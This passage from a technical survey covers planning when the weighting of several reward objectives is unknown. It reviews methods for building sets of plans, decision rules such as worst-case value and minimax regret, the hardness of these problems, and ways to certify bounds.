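The earlier solves give the ceiling of 6.8. The best score is 10 at weight 0 and 6 at weight 0.5, and the straight line between these points reaches 6.8 at weight 0.4. After the fifth solve, no ties remain to check, so the set is complete.

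Checking the ties is enough because a single plan is the best in the set from each tie to the next. Its score is linear over that interval and the true best score is convex, so the gap between them is convex and must be largest at an end. This result goes back to Cheng's 1988 thesis on planning with incomplete observations. It also explains why checking the corners was not enough in the mine example. The regret of a single plan is convex over all weightings, so it peaks at a corner, as C's regret of 4 does. The regret of a set is the minimum of several such functions, which need not be convex, so it can peak in the middle.

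With two motives, this is essentially the chord algorithm. Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2013), in *How good is the Chord algorithm?*, recall that it exactly recovers a curve with N corners after 2N − 1 solves. N solves find the plans at the corners, and the other N − 1 confirm that nothing better lies between neighbours. The mine has three plans and took five solves.

N can be huge or infinite, so planners often settle for a set that is accurate to within some tolerance. Daskalakis and his co-authors compare the number of solves an algorithm makes to find such a set with the smallest number that could suffice for the same problem. They prove that no algorithm, even a randomised one, keeps this ratio below a fixed constant on every problem, because the algorithm has to find the curve as it runs. The unavoidable ratio grows very slowly as the range of values widens or the tolerance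 shrinks, and on roughly uniform random problems the chord algorithm's expected ratio grows no faster.

### Solvers that make mistakes

Optimistic linear support needs an exact solution at each weighting it tries, which may take too long for large MDPs. Roijers and colleagues give an approximate version for solvers that always reach at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best score. Such a solver may return a plan that isn't best at any weighting, so the algorithm recomputes all the ties whenever it adds a plan. It also raises its ceilings to allow for the solver's error. It stops after finitely many solves, and its set then contains, for every weighting, a plan that reaches at least that same fraction of the best score.

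The test problem was road maintenance, where two contractors with three jobs each had to balance cost against traffic delays. Over 12 problems, the exact method took 40 minutes on average. The approximate version, limited to 20 seconds per solve, averaged under three minutes and matched the exact result on about 42% of the problems. The solver in this test had no known ε, so the guarantee does not apply to these results.

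A second method in the same paper samples weightings from a prior, for designers who expect some weightings more than others. With a prior over weightings that put at least half the weight on cost, and 10 seconds per solve, the method's largest error in that half of the range averaged 43, against 56 for approximate optimistic linear support. Over the whole range, its largest error averaged 71, against 56. A prior can therefore save effort, but designers who use a wrong one risk larger errors.

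Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, developed a related greedy method for robots. Botros, Wilde and colleagues, in *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, then extended it to imperfect solvers. They minimise costs, but the method is the same for scores:

1. Solve at the n corners, which enclose all the weightings in one region.
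2. In each region, lay a flat surface through the best scores at its n corners. Because the best score is convex, it lies on or below this surface.
3. Use a linear program to find the weighting where the surface rises furthest above the plans found at the region's corners. The height of this gap is an upper bound on the regret in the region.
4. Solve at that weighting in the region with the largest bound, split the region there into at most n smaller ones, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the bound is small enough.

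With two motives, this rule picks the same weightings as optimistic linear support. With more motives, it uses only the n plans of one region at a time.

Botros and colleagues compared the greedy method with evenly spread weightings on a vehicle with a limited turning circle. The objectives were to keep the path short and the ride comfortable, then to limit the sharpest jerk and avoid risky areas. Each entry below gives the average largest regret over 1,000 random weightings, first for the evenly spread weightings and then for the greedy method.

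| Weightings solved | 2 motives | 3 motives | 4 motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 more than the number of motives | 0.25, 0.06 | 0.67, 0.15 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| 10 more | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.65, 0.07 | 0.48, 0.10 |
| 20 more | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.51, 0.03 | 0.34, 0.05 |

With three motives, the greedy method did better with 6 weightings than even spacing did with 23. Even spacing does badly here because it puts many samples in large parts of the range where the best path barely changes, and few in the small part where the path changes quickly.

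The advantage depends on the solver. In a second test, 20 vehicles had to visit 20 places before their deadlines, and the plans came from a heuristic search instead of an exact solver. The original method stopped improving after three rounds, and evenly spaced weightings overtook it. A poor plan at one weighting can make the best score there look lower than it is, so the estimated gaps can fall to zero while better plans remain to be found. The adapted version lets every weighting use the best plan found so far from any solve, and keeps sampling when the estimated gaps reach zero. With the better heuristic, it needed 7 weightings to match what even spacing achieved with 22. The adapted version also has a proven bound if the cost of the solver's plan is always within a factor α of the lowest possible. But Botros and colleagues advise that evenly spaced weightings can be more robust when the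 solver is unreliable.

### One test weighting for each vertex

Adaptive methods choose their weightings as they go, so they don't settle how many weightings are needed to test a finished set. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, answers this for a planner that must reserve some first actions before it learns the weighting. For example, a dispatch hub may have to book loading bays before its customers say how much they care about speed, fuel and careful handling. After learning the weighting, the planner can start with any reserved action and plan the rest freely. Yang calls the reserved actions a menu and defines the menu's loss as its largest regret over all weightings. Each weight can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so a motive can also count against a plan.

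The feature polytope is the convex hull of all achievable value vectors, and its vertices are the vectors that no mixture of the others can reproduce. A menu loses nothing if and only if, for every vertex, one of the menu's actions can lead there. One weighting per vertex is enough to test this, provided that vertex alone is best under it. A menu that misses the vertex can then achieve only strictly lower scores under that weighting. The same weightings work for every menu. In the mine, the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are enough, because B, C and A are each the only best plan at one of them.

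Some problems need the full number of weightings. Suppose each of v actions leads directly to a different vertex. Dropping an action causes a loss only at weightings where its vertex alone is best, and each weighting has at most one such vertex. The tester therefore needs v weightings to detect every possible omission.

A short list of tests does not make planning easy, because someone has to know the vertices before choosing the weightings. Which weightings are chosen also matters more than how many. Yang gives an example with outcomes (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), where the menu keeps only the first two. One of these two is best at all four corners of the allowed range, where each weight is 1 or −1. Under the weighting (1, 0), however, the omitted outcome (1, 2) scores 1 and the other two score 0.

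Yang also proves that the loss of an imperfect menu equals the largest L1 distance from any vertex to the convex hull of what the menu can achieve. Suppose the outcomes are (0, 0), (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the menu keeps the first two. The missing outcome is at distance 4 from the first and 2 from the second, but only 0.5 from the mixture (1.5, 3), so the loss is 0.5. The planner doesn't have to run the mixture, because the weighting is known when it chooses, and the better of two outcomes under that weighting scores at least as much as any mixture of them.

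For a mine without C, the formula gives a loss of 2, because C's vector, (6, 6), is at distance 2 from the nearest mixture of A and B. This is twice the earlier regret of 1 because Yang's range includes the weighting (1, 1), whose entries sum to two. Under that weighting, C scores 12, while A and B each score 10.

Checking a menu can be very hard when the planner has only the graph of possible moves and no list of vertices. Yang builds graphs in which each path represents one way of setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. A menu then misses nothing exactly when the formula holds under every setting. This makes verification coNP-complete, even with only two first actions and any loss below 1 allowed. A single missed path quickly proves that a menu fails, but unless NP equals coNP, some lossless menus have no short proof that they are lossless. Finding the smallest menu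 is harder still, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the planner has to choose a menu that passes this check for every path.

These worst-case results assume that the number of motives grows with the problem. If that number is fixed and each step adds at most one unit to one motive, verification takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest menu remains NP-complete for two or more motives. Yang's algorithm takes time exponential only in the number of vertices, so it is practical when there are few. However, even with two motives, the number of vertices can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph.

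### Counting plans instead of weightings

The number of weightings a planner solves can differ from the number of plans it has to keep. If the same plan is best at every corner, it is at least as good as any other on every motive, so one plan is enough, although finding that out took n solves. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of a physician choosing a radiation treatment. Solving at many weightings takes computer time, but the physician has to study each proposed treatment closely, so many extra solves are justified if they shorten the list. The chord algorithm's output can always be cut down to at most twice the smallest number of plans that achieves the required accuracy.

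A complete set may also be far larger than necessary. Suppose the achievable value vectors form a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Every point on the arc is best for some weighting, so a complete set is infinite. But two plans, one at each end, have a largest regret of only 2.07. Three plans at equal angles reduce it to 0.58, five to 0.16, and nine to 0.04. Halving the angle between neighboring plans cuts the largest regret to roughly a quarter. Guaranteeing the regret of these five plans through the distance bound would take about 60 evenly spaced weightings.

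How much the planner must store also depends on how much planning it can do later. A complete set of finished plans needs one plan per vertex, while a menu of first actions can be much smaller. Yang gives an example in which one first action leads to a series of yes-or-no choices, each of which adds either one unit or nothing to a different motive. Because each motive may count for or against a plan, ten motives require 1,024 finished plans. But the planner loses nothing by storing only the first action if it has time to plan the rest once the weighting is known.

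### One plan, two plans or more

The need for training, approval and rehearsal can limit the number of finished plans to a handful. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, fix this number at k and look for the set of k plans with the smallest maximum regret. Their planner starts with a finite list of candidate MDPs, which may differ in rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. The true one becomes known just before a plan has to run. For example, a rescue team may prepare for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learn on arrival which roads are blocked.

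Each plan must determine its action from the current state alone. If a plan had memory, its actions could depend on which candidate early experience had shown to be true, so a single plan could combine several plans.

The algorithm, KAPS, uses an outer search to divide the candidates into k groups and an inner search to find, for each group, the plan with the lowest maximum regret. Adding a candidate to a group can never lower this maximum regret, so the outer search can discard a partial grouping as soon as it is worse than the best complete grouping found so far. Lutz and her co-authors prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. Their proof uses candidates that differ in their transitions.

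KAPS was tested on six problems: disaster rescue, power management, machine maintenance and three small navigation games. In every one, adding a second plan cut the largest regret more than any later addition did, and further plans helped less and less. Two plans were enough to remove the regret altogether in power management and in Frozen Lake, a game of crossing ice with holes in it.

The maintenance problem is the closest to an unknown weighting, because its candidates differ only in their rewards. A machine wears down in steps, and the planner can wait, service it, repair it or replace it. The 18 candidates pair each of three repair prices with each of six replacement prices. Since the total cost is linear in both prices, the candidates are different weightings of the same motives.

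The mine has the same pattern over all weightings. The best single plan is C, with a largest regret of 4. The best pair is A and B, with a largest regret of 1, and all three plans together have no regret. If a company prepared C first and could add only one more plan, its largest regret would still be 4. KAPS therefore optimises the whole set together.

Six small benchmarks make the advantage of a second plan plausible, but they don't show that it holds in general. A problem with many equally important and very different candidates could need many plans. Lutz and colleagues also measure regret only on the listed candidates. If the mine's list contained just the two corners, A and B would have a regret of zero, and the regret of 1 at equal weights would not be measured.

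### Adding a plan for the worst reward

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, also build a set one plan at a time, but they aim to maximize the set's worst-case value, which is the score of its best plan under the weighting where that score is lowest. Their algorithm starts with the best plan for a random weighting. It then repeatedly finds the weighting where the set does worst, solves the MDP for that weighting, and adds the resulting plan. It stops when the new plan scores no higher under that weighting than the set already did.

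Zahavy and his co-authors allow negative weights and limit the length of the weight vector, so putting more weight against one motive leaves less to put against the others. Under these conditions, they prove that every added plan strictly raises the worst-case value. When the algorithm stops, no plan can beat the set at its worst weighting, so no larger set could have a higher worst-case value. At any stage, the planner can keep only the plans that do best at the current worst weighting without lowering the worst-case value.

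A set that is ideal by this standard can still have a large regret. In the mine, with non-negative weights that sum to one, C alone has a worst-case value of 6. Adding A and B cannot raise it, because no plan scores more than 6 at equal weights. But C has a regret of 4 at the corners, where the company could have earned 10. An operator who only needs to guarantee a minimum income can therefore drop A and B, which are inactive at the worst weighting, while one who wants to exploit whatever prices turn up needs all three plans.

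In a grid world with several kinds of items to collect or avoid, Zahavy and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler ways of choosing weightings: at random, or one motive at a time. They also measured the average score on 500 random rewards, which the algorithm does not try to maximise. It reached 0.1 with four plans, while the simpler methods needed seven and nine. A planner can score higher with the same plans by combining them. In each state, it considers taking each possible action and then following one of the stored plans, and it picks the action that leads to the highest score under the revealed weighting. This may be an action that none of the stored plans would choose in that state. The technique is called generalised policy improvement. It never does worse than following the best stored plan from start to finish, and in the grid world it did better.

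## Choosing one plan when the weighting stays unknown

If the planner must act without knowing the weighting, it can still score each plan under every weighting the designers allow, but it needs a rule for using those scores to choose one plan.

### Three decision rules

Suppose the choice is between P = (10, 2) and Q = (3, 3), and the designers allow every weighting. With weight w on the first motive, P scores 2 + 8w and Q always scores 3.

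The most demanding rule prefers one plan to another only if it scores at least as high under every allowed weighting. It cannot rank P against Q here, because P scores higher when w is above 1/8 and Q scores higher when w is below it. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) provides a foundation for this rule. It shows that people who satisfy the other usual axioms of expected utility, but may decline to rank some pairs of options, behave as if they had a set of utility functions and preferred one option to another only when its expected utility was at least as high under every function in the set. The rule respects the independence axiom, which the weakest-motive ranking violates, but it may leave several plans unbeaten. It can rank more pairs of plans as the range of weightings narrows. If the designers can rule out weights below 1/8 on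 the first motive, the rule selects P.

The other two rules always produce a ranking, but they order P and Q differently. Maximising the worst-case value selects Q, because Q never scores below 3, while P can score 2. Minimising the largest regret selects P, because P scores at most 1 below Q, while Q can score 7 below P.

| Plan | All weight on the first motive | All weight on the second | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
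|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| P with probability 7/8, otherwise Q | 9.125 | 2.125 | 2.125 | 0.875 |

The mixture in the last row has a lower maximum expected regret than either plan. If the planner runs P with probability p and Q otherwise, its expected value vector is (3 + 7p, 3 − p). Its expected regret is 7(1 − p) when all the weight is on the first motive and p when all of it is on the second. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 7/8, where both equal 0.875. But this is an average over the random choice of plan. With probability 1/8 the planner runs Q, and its regret may then be as high as 7. Designers who will run the plan only once may prefer P, whose regret is never more than 1.

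Adding a plan can also change which of the existing plans minimises the largest regret, even if the new plan isn't chosen. Suppose the planner can't randomise, and add R = (0, 12) to the list. The largest regret is now 10 for P (against R), 9 for Q and 10 for R (against P), so the rule switches from P to Q. Choosing by worst-case value avoids this because a plan's worst-case value doesn't depend on the other plans. The statistician Leonard Savage first suggested minimising the largest regret, though he didn't endorse it, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009).

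### Why the corners are enough

Designers can often state what they know about the weighting as linear constraints, such as "safety counts at least twice as much as speed". The weightings that satisfy these constraints form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners u₁, …, uₘ. Every weighting in it is a weighted average of the corners, w = λ₁u₁ + … + λₘuₘ, where the λs are non-negative and sum to one.

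For a fixed plan with value vector V, the score is therefore the same average of its scores at the corners:

w · V = λ₁(u₁ · V) + … + λₘ(uₘ · V).

An average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so the plan's worst-case value occurs at a corner.

For regret, let V* belong to the best plan under w. The regret of the fixed plan is

w · (V* − V) = λ₁ u₁ · (V* − V) + … + λₘ uₘ · (V* − V).

At each corner uⱼ, the plan that achieves V* scores no more than the best plan for that corner, so uⱼ · (V* − V) is at most the fixed plan's regret there. The fixed plan's regret under w is therefore at most a weighted average of its regrets at the corners, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

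If the mining company limits w to between 0.3 and 0.7, it needs to check plan C only at those two values. The regret is 1 at both, so it is at most 1 everywhere between them. With ten motives and no limits on the weighting, there are ten corners to check instead of the regular grid's 92,378 points. Checking only the corners also works for a randomised plan, but not for a prepared set of plans, whose regret can peak between the corners.

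### A linear programme for a finite list of rewards

Checking a given plan is easy, but the planner also has to find the best one among a vast number of plans. The standard method describes a plan by its visit frequencies. Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times the plan takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted like rewards. The plan's value under a reward function r is the sum of r(s, a) f(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum, written r · f, is linear in f.

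A list of non-negative numbers f comes from some plan exactly when the visits balance. For every state s′,

Σ f(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a),

where α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side adds up the visits to s′ over all actions, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. To recover the plan, the planner takes each action in a state with probability proportional to its frequency there.

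Given candidate rewards r₁, …, rₘ, the plan with the highest worst-case value comes from this linear programme:

maximise t, subject to rⱼ · f ≥ t for every j, and the balance equations.

For regret, the planner first solves an ordinary MDP for each candidate to find its best value vⱼ, and then solves

minimise δ, subject to vⱼ − rⱼ · f ≤ δ for every j, and the balance equations.

With 100 states, five actions and 20 candidates, each programme has 501 variables, 100 balance equations and 20 further constraints, which is small for a modern solver. In the choice between P and Q, the only free number is p, the constraints are 7(1 − p) ≤ δ and p ≤ δ, and the solution is again p = 7/8. A plan that is optimal against the listed rewards is also optimal against every average of them, by the corner argument.

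### Where the difficulty returns

The programme is small only if the list is short. Suppose each of ten motives may have a weight between 0.05 and 0.15. Each corner of the set of possible weightings has five weights at the upper limit and five at the lower, so there are 252 corners. With 20 motives and limits of 0.025 and 0.075, there are 184,756. If each entry of the reward function has its own range, an MDP with ten states and five actions has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a thousand trillion.

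Optimising worst-case value remains manageable even then. When each reward can vary independently within its own range, every plan does worst with all rewards at their lower limits, because visit frequencies are never negative. The planner can therefore solve one ordinary MDP with those rewards. For more general linear limits, finding the worst reward for a given plan is a linear programme, and Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, use duality to fold it into the linear programme that chooses the plan.

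Regret has no such shortcut, because the reward that gives a plan the most regret depends on which alternative is best under that reward. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) reports that Xu and Mannor's *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009) proved that finding the plan that minimizes maximum regret is NP-hard when linear constraints define the possible rewards.

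Without randomisation, finding the best plan is hard even with two candidate rewards. Suppose a planner must divide parcels of different sizes between two candidate rewards, each equal to the total size it receives, and wants the smaller total to be as large as possible. Tossing a coin for each parcel gives both rewards half the total on average. Finding the best assignment without randomising would reveal whether the parcels can be split into two groups of equal total size, which is the NP-hard partition problem. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found a similar contrast in a model that limits how many states can deviate from their expected parameters. When only rewards are uncertain, an efficient method exists for randomised plans, but finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard even if only one final reward may deviate.

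The corner argument fails when transition probabilities are uncertain. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with a discount factor of 0.5. The first step leads to a goal worth 2 with probability 1 − x and to a side state otherwise. One plan returns from the side state to the start and tries again, while the other gets nothing there. The first plan's lead is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but reaches about 0.07 near x = 0.54. Checking only the two end values would therefore suggest that the plans are equally good. The lead is not linear in x because the first plan can face the same uncertain step repeatedly. Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking the largest regret of one given plan is coNP-hard under uncertain transitions, including when the uncertainty at each state and action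 is independent of the rest.

Lutz and colleagues prove hardness for a finite list of MDPs by turning a logical formula into a planning problem. Each clause becomes an MDP, each variable becomes a state, and each action sets a variable to true or false. A deterministic plan without memory has zero regret in all the MDPs only if its settings satisfy every clause. Their exact search still found a provably best single plan for 9 of 13 test problems within a five-minute limit, compared with 3 for an older exact method. One of the nine had 501 states and 18 candidate MDPs, and took 9 seconds.

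Ordinary MDPs can be solved step by step, and Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) apply the same approach to regret in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. They add up how much each action loses relative to the best one, and let an adversary choose new costs and transitions at every step. They present this as exact when the uncertainties are independent, but even then it can overstate a plan's regret. Suppose a driver can pay a toll of 5 or go to a junction where two roads each cost either 0 or 10. The driver plans to go to the junction and take the left road. The largest possible regret is 10, when the left road costs 10 and the right one is free. But a step-by-step adversary can first make both roads cost 10, so that skipping the toll loses 5, and then make the right road free, so that turning left loses another 10. The total is 15, which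 is more than the plan's regret under any single set of prices.

The sum is still a valid upper bound. When the uncertainties are linked, Rigter and colleagues tighten the bound by letting the adversary change the model only once every n steps, which takes more computation.

### Solving with the rewards that matter

When there are too many corners to list, the planner can look for the few that matter. Regan and Boutilier's first method does this in rounds:

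1. Solve the regret programme for a short list of rewards. The answer is a lower bound on the regret that any plan must risk, because it ignores all the other rewards.
2. Search the whole allowed set for the reward under which the resulting plan has the most regret. This regret is an upper bound.
3. Stop if the two bounds meet. Otherwise, add the new reward to the list and repeat.

The final list is a finite set of rewards that stands in for all the others. On random MDPs with ten states and five actions, the gap between the bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds. Step 2 is the slow part because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Letting these variables take fractional values made the search far faster, with an average error in the final regret well under 10%. But the approximate search can miss the worst reward, so the planner loses the upper bound's guarantee.

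Their second paper speeds up step 2 by first computing every plan that is best for some allowed reward. The adversary's best alternative is always one of these, so the search needs only one small linear programme for each. This was about ten times faster on MDPs with three to seven states. Xu and Mannor's programme, which puts all these plans into a single calculation, took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 of them. The number of such plans depends mainly on how many independent parameters the reward has. These are averages over 20 random MDPs with 64 states:

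| Reward parameters | Plans that are best for some reward | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

An incomplete set of plans is often enough. If the best plan in the set scores within ε of the true best for every weighting, then the plan chosen using that set has a maximum regret within 2ε of the lowest possible. On a problem with six parameters and 256 states, 500 plans brought the average relative error in the estimated regret below 2%. Finding those plans took under two hours, and each later regret calculation took less than 0.4 seconds.

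Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, list the plans faster by dividing the set of rewards into regions, each with its own best plan, and moving from each region to its neighbours. In their tests, this was orders of magnitude faster than Regan and Boutilier's method. The running time grows in proportion to the number of plans, so the method doesn't help when that number is enormous.

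### Choosing the next question

A planner that cannot learn the whole weighting may still be able to ask a few questions about it, using the largest regret as a guide to which ones to ask. In the choice between P and Q, asking whether the first motive's weight is at least 1/8 identifies the better plan whatever the answer. Asking whether it is at least 1/2 halves the range of possible weights, but if the answer is no, P can still lose 1 and Q can still lose 3.

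Regan and Boutilier ask people whether the reward for a particular state and action is at least the midpoint of its current range. For each state and action, they multiply the width of the reward's range by how often the current plan, or the adversary's best alternative, visits that pair, and they ask about the pair with the highest product. A reward uncertain by 10 units with a visit frequency of 0.1 has a product of 1, while one uncertain by 2 units with a frequency of 3 has a product of 6. They stop asking when the plan's largest possible regret is small enough.

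On random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges still had 68% of their original total width, so the method didn't need to resolve most of the uncertainty about the rewards. Always asking about the widest range cut the total width to 16% but reduced the regret more slowly. After the first few questions, the regret-based method also reached better worst-case values than methods that planned for worst-case value throughout. In a larger test with 900 state-action pairs, a planner divided computing resources between two servers. It reduced the largest regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs.

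In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier also have the planner update its set of plans between questions. Each answer rules out some rewards, so the planner can drop plans that are no longer best for any remaining reward and use the space for new ones. The test case was a system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks such as hand-washing. The reward has 12 unknown parameters, and the system's designers must balance finishing the task against delay, intrusive prompts and calls to a caregiver.

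The planner found the optimal plan after about 60 questions, with fewer than 5% of the relevant plans in memory and ten seconds of updating per question. It needed about 12 questions to cut the bound on its regret to a fifth of the starting level. A planner with a fixed set of plans needed almost 35 questions to achieve the same reduction, and stopped making progress soon afterwards.

In the earlier tests, the answers came from a known true reward and were always correct. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to later work, but a single one can make the planner exclude the true reward from then on.

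### The scale of each candidate

Both worst-case value and largest regret compare numbers across different rewards, so they depend on the scale of each reward. If we treat the two extreme weightings in the first example as separate candidate rewards, P scores 10 under the first and 2 under the second, while Q scores 3 under both. Multiplying the second reward by ten leaves its ranking of plans unchanged but reverses the choice between P and Q under both rules.

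| Scale of the candidates | P's scores | Q's scores | Choice by worst-case value | Choice by largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10 and 2 | 3 and 3 | Q | P |
| Second multiplied by ten | 10 and 20 | 3 and 30 | P | Q |
| Each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | tie | tie |

Adding a constant to one candidate reward is less harmful. It can change which plan has the best worst-case value, but it doesn't change the regrets, because the constant cancels when the planner compares two plans under the same reward. Neither change affects the demanding rule, which requires a plan to win under every candidate.

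Data about people's choices rarely determine the scale of the reward. Someone who always picks the better of two options would make the same choices if the reward were multiplied by ten. Models of noisy choice can be used to estimate the size of a difference in reward from how consistently people choose. But people may be very consistent about a trivial difference that is easy to see, and inconsistent about an important one that is hard to judge.

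Regan and Boutilier point out that their questions can take the form of a standard gamble, a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery over two others. The answers determine the relative sizes of one person's rewards, but not how much one person's best outcome should count relative to another's, which matters if the candidate weightings come from different people.

Rescaling every candidate to run from 0 to 1 is a choice of scale, and in the last row of the table it makes a difference of 1 count as much as a difference of 7. Requiring weights to sum to one is also a choice of scale. Suppose the weighting is either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). P scores 9.2 or 2.8 and Q always scores 3, so designers using worst-case value choose Q. If the first motive is money and they state everything in money, the weightings become (1, 1/9) and (1, 9). The trade-offs are the same, but P now scores about 10.2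 or 28 and Q about 3.3 or 30, so they choose P. Designers who use either rule therefore need a reason for their scale as well as for their range of weightings.

### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Xu and Mannor argue that a worst-case plan may be mediocre under every plausible reward. It also depends heavily on the boundary of the allowed set, which designers often draw by rough judgement. It ignores the designers' best guess at the reward, which may be close to the truth. In the first example, the planner gives up as much as 7 points to avoid losing 1.

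Xu and Mannor's remedy is to give some weight to the best guess. Their planner maximises λ times the value under the best guess plus 1 − λ times the worst-case value. A single procedure finds the best plans for all λ from 0 to 1, so the designers can compare the trade-offs before choosing λ. If the best guess for P and Q is equal weights, P scores 6 under it and has a combined score of 6λ + 2(1 − λ), which exceeds Q's 3 when λ is above 0.25. In a machine-maintenance example, lowering λ from 1 to 0 cut the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7 but raised the expected cost from about 16.8 to 18.8.

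If the designers can attach probabilities to the weightings, they can discount the least likely ones. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* studies percentile criteria, which rank plans by the highest score each reaches with, say, 90% probability. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. P scores at least 3.2 under nine of these ten weightings, so it beats Q on the 90% criterion. This criterion doesn't measure how bad the remaining case is, but conditional value at risk does, by averaging the scores in the worst cases. P averages 2.8 over the worst two weightings, so Q wins, and 3.2 over the worst three, so P wins. Both rules compromise between the average and the worst case, and both need probabilities that the designers can defend. The averages also depend on the scale of the candidates. Some forms of the percentile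 problem can be solved efficiently, while others are highly intractable.

Minimising regret needs no probabilities, and it can be less cautious than maximising worst-case value, as a method for training language models shows. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a learned reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. They assume that for each prompt the true scores differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total across all possible answers. The paper states this assumption using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This allows for a whole distribution of rewards, but only the average reward matters, so the simpler description is enough.

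This set of rewards is a polytope, and at each corner the whole error falls on a single answer. If the model gives answer i a probability πᵢ and a learned score rᵢ, its largest regret is

δ + max (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ,

where the maximum runs over all answers. The danger comes from answers that score well but that the model rarely gives, since one of them may really be the best.

For example, suppose three answers have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. Minimising the largest regret gives them probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0, which limits regret to 0.75, whereas always giving the first answer risks a regret of 1. Maximising worst-case value splits the probability equally between the first two answers, because this rule penalises a high probability on any one answer, regardless of its rank. When the learned ranking is correct, Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule never does worse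 than the worst-case value rule, and in this example it does better.

A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so the practical method samples a group of them and adds a bonus to the reward of those that the adversary would probably favour. The allowed error grows as the model moves away from its starting point, where the reward model is less reliable. Wang and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters, using a larger "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward. These are the highest gold scores during training, as improvements over the starting model and averaged over five runs:

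| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with sampled bonus and growing error allowance | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Worst-case planning did worse here than ignoring the uncertainty, which supports the criticism that it is too cautious. The evidence that using regret instead solves the problem is weaker, because the simpler regret method also did worse than both standard methods, and the gain over them depended on the refinements. Wang and colleagues never used the gold model to update the language model, but they used it to set the initial error allowance and tune other settings. A team without a trusted second reward model would have to choose δ some other way, and would not know when training had reached its peak.

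## Proving bounds for weightings that were not tried

If the designers can list the corners of the allowed range, checking a single plan's regret at each corner bounds its regret for every weighting in between. This check is impractical when there are too many corners, and it is not enough when the planner has several plans, because their joint regret can peak between corners. In those cases, the planner needs a bound for weightings it has not solved, and others need a way to check that bound without repeating the planning.

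### What a checker has to verify

A certificate for one weighting gives a lower bound on a plan's score and an upper bound on the score of any plan. The plan's regret is at most the difference between the two bounds.

For the first claim, the certificate lists the plan's value vector in every state. The checker confirms that these vectors satisfy the Bellman equation for each motive separately. It needs to do this only once per plan, because the value vector gives the exact score at every weighting.

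For the second claim, the certificate lists a ceiling U(s) for every state, and the checker confirms that for every state s and action a

U(s) ≥ w · r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′).

If all these inequalities hold, no plan that starts in s can score more than U(s). For any first action, the immediate reward plus the discounted upper bound for the next state is at most U(s), and the same holds at every later step.

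Suppose a machine can run normally, which earns 1, or run hard, which earns 4 but forces one step of repair that earns nothing. Let γ = 0.9, and let the proposed ceilings on value be 22 when the machine is ready and 20 when it needs repair. The check computes 1 + 0.9 × 22 = 20.8 for running normally, 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 for running hard, and 0.9 × 22 = 19.8 for repair. None of these exceeds the ceiling for its state, so 22 is a valid bound when the machine is ready. The optimal value there is about 21.05, but the check doesn't require computing it. With ceilings of 21 and 19, the check would fail because running hard would give 21.1, which exceeds 21.

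The check doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) apply this to a different kind of claim, that a plan satisfies a logical specification with probability one. With a suitable reward, the value function of a plan that satisfies the specification also encodes a proof that it does. A learning algorithm could therefore supply the function, and testing it separately against the proof rules would catch its errors. They checked such proofs on a small grid world, one specification at a time.

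### Interpolating between solved weightings

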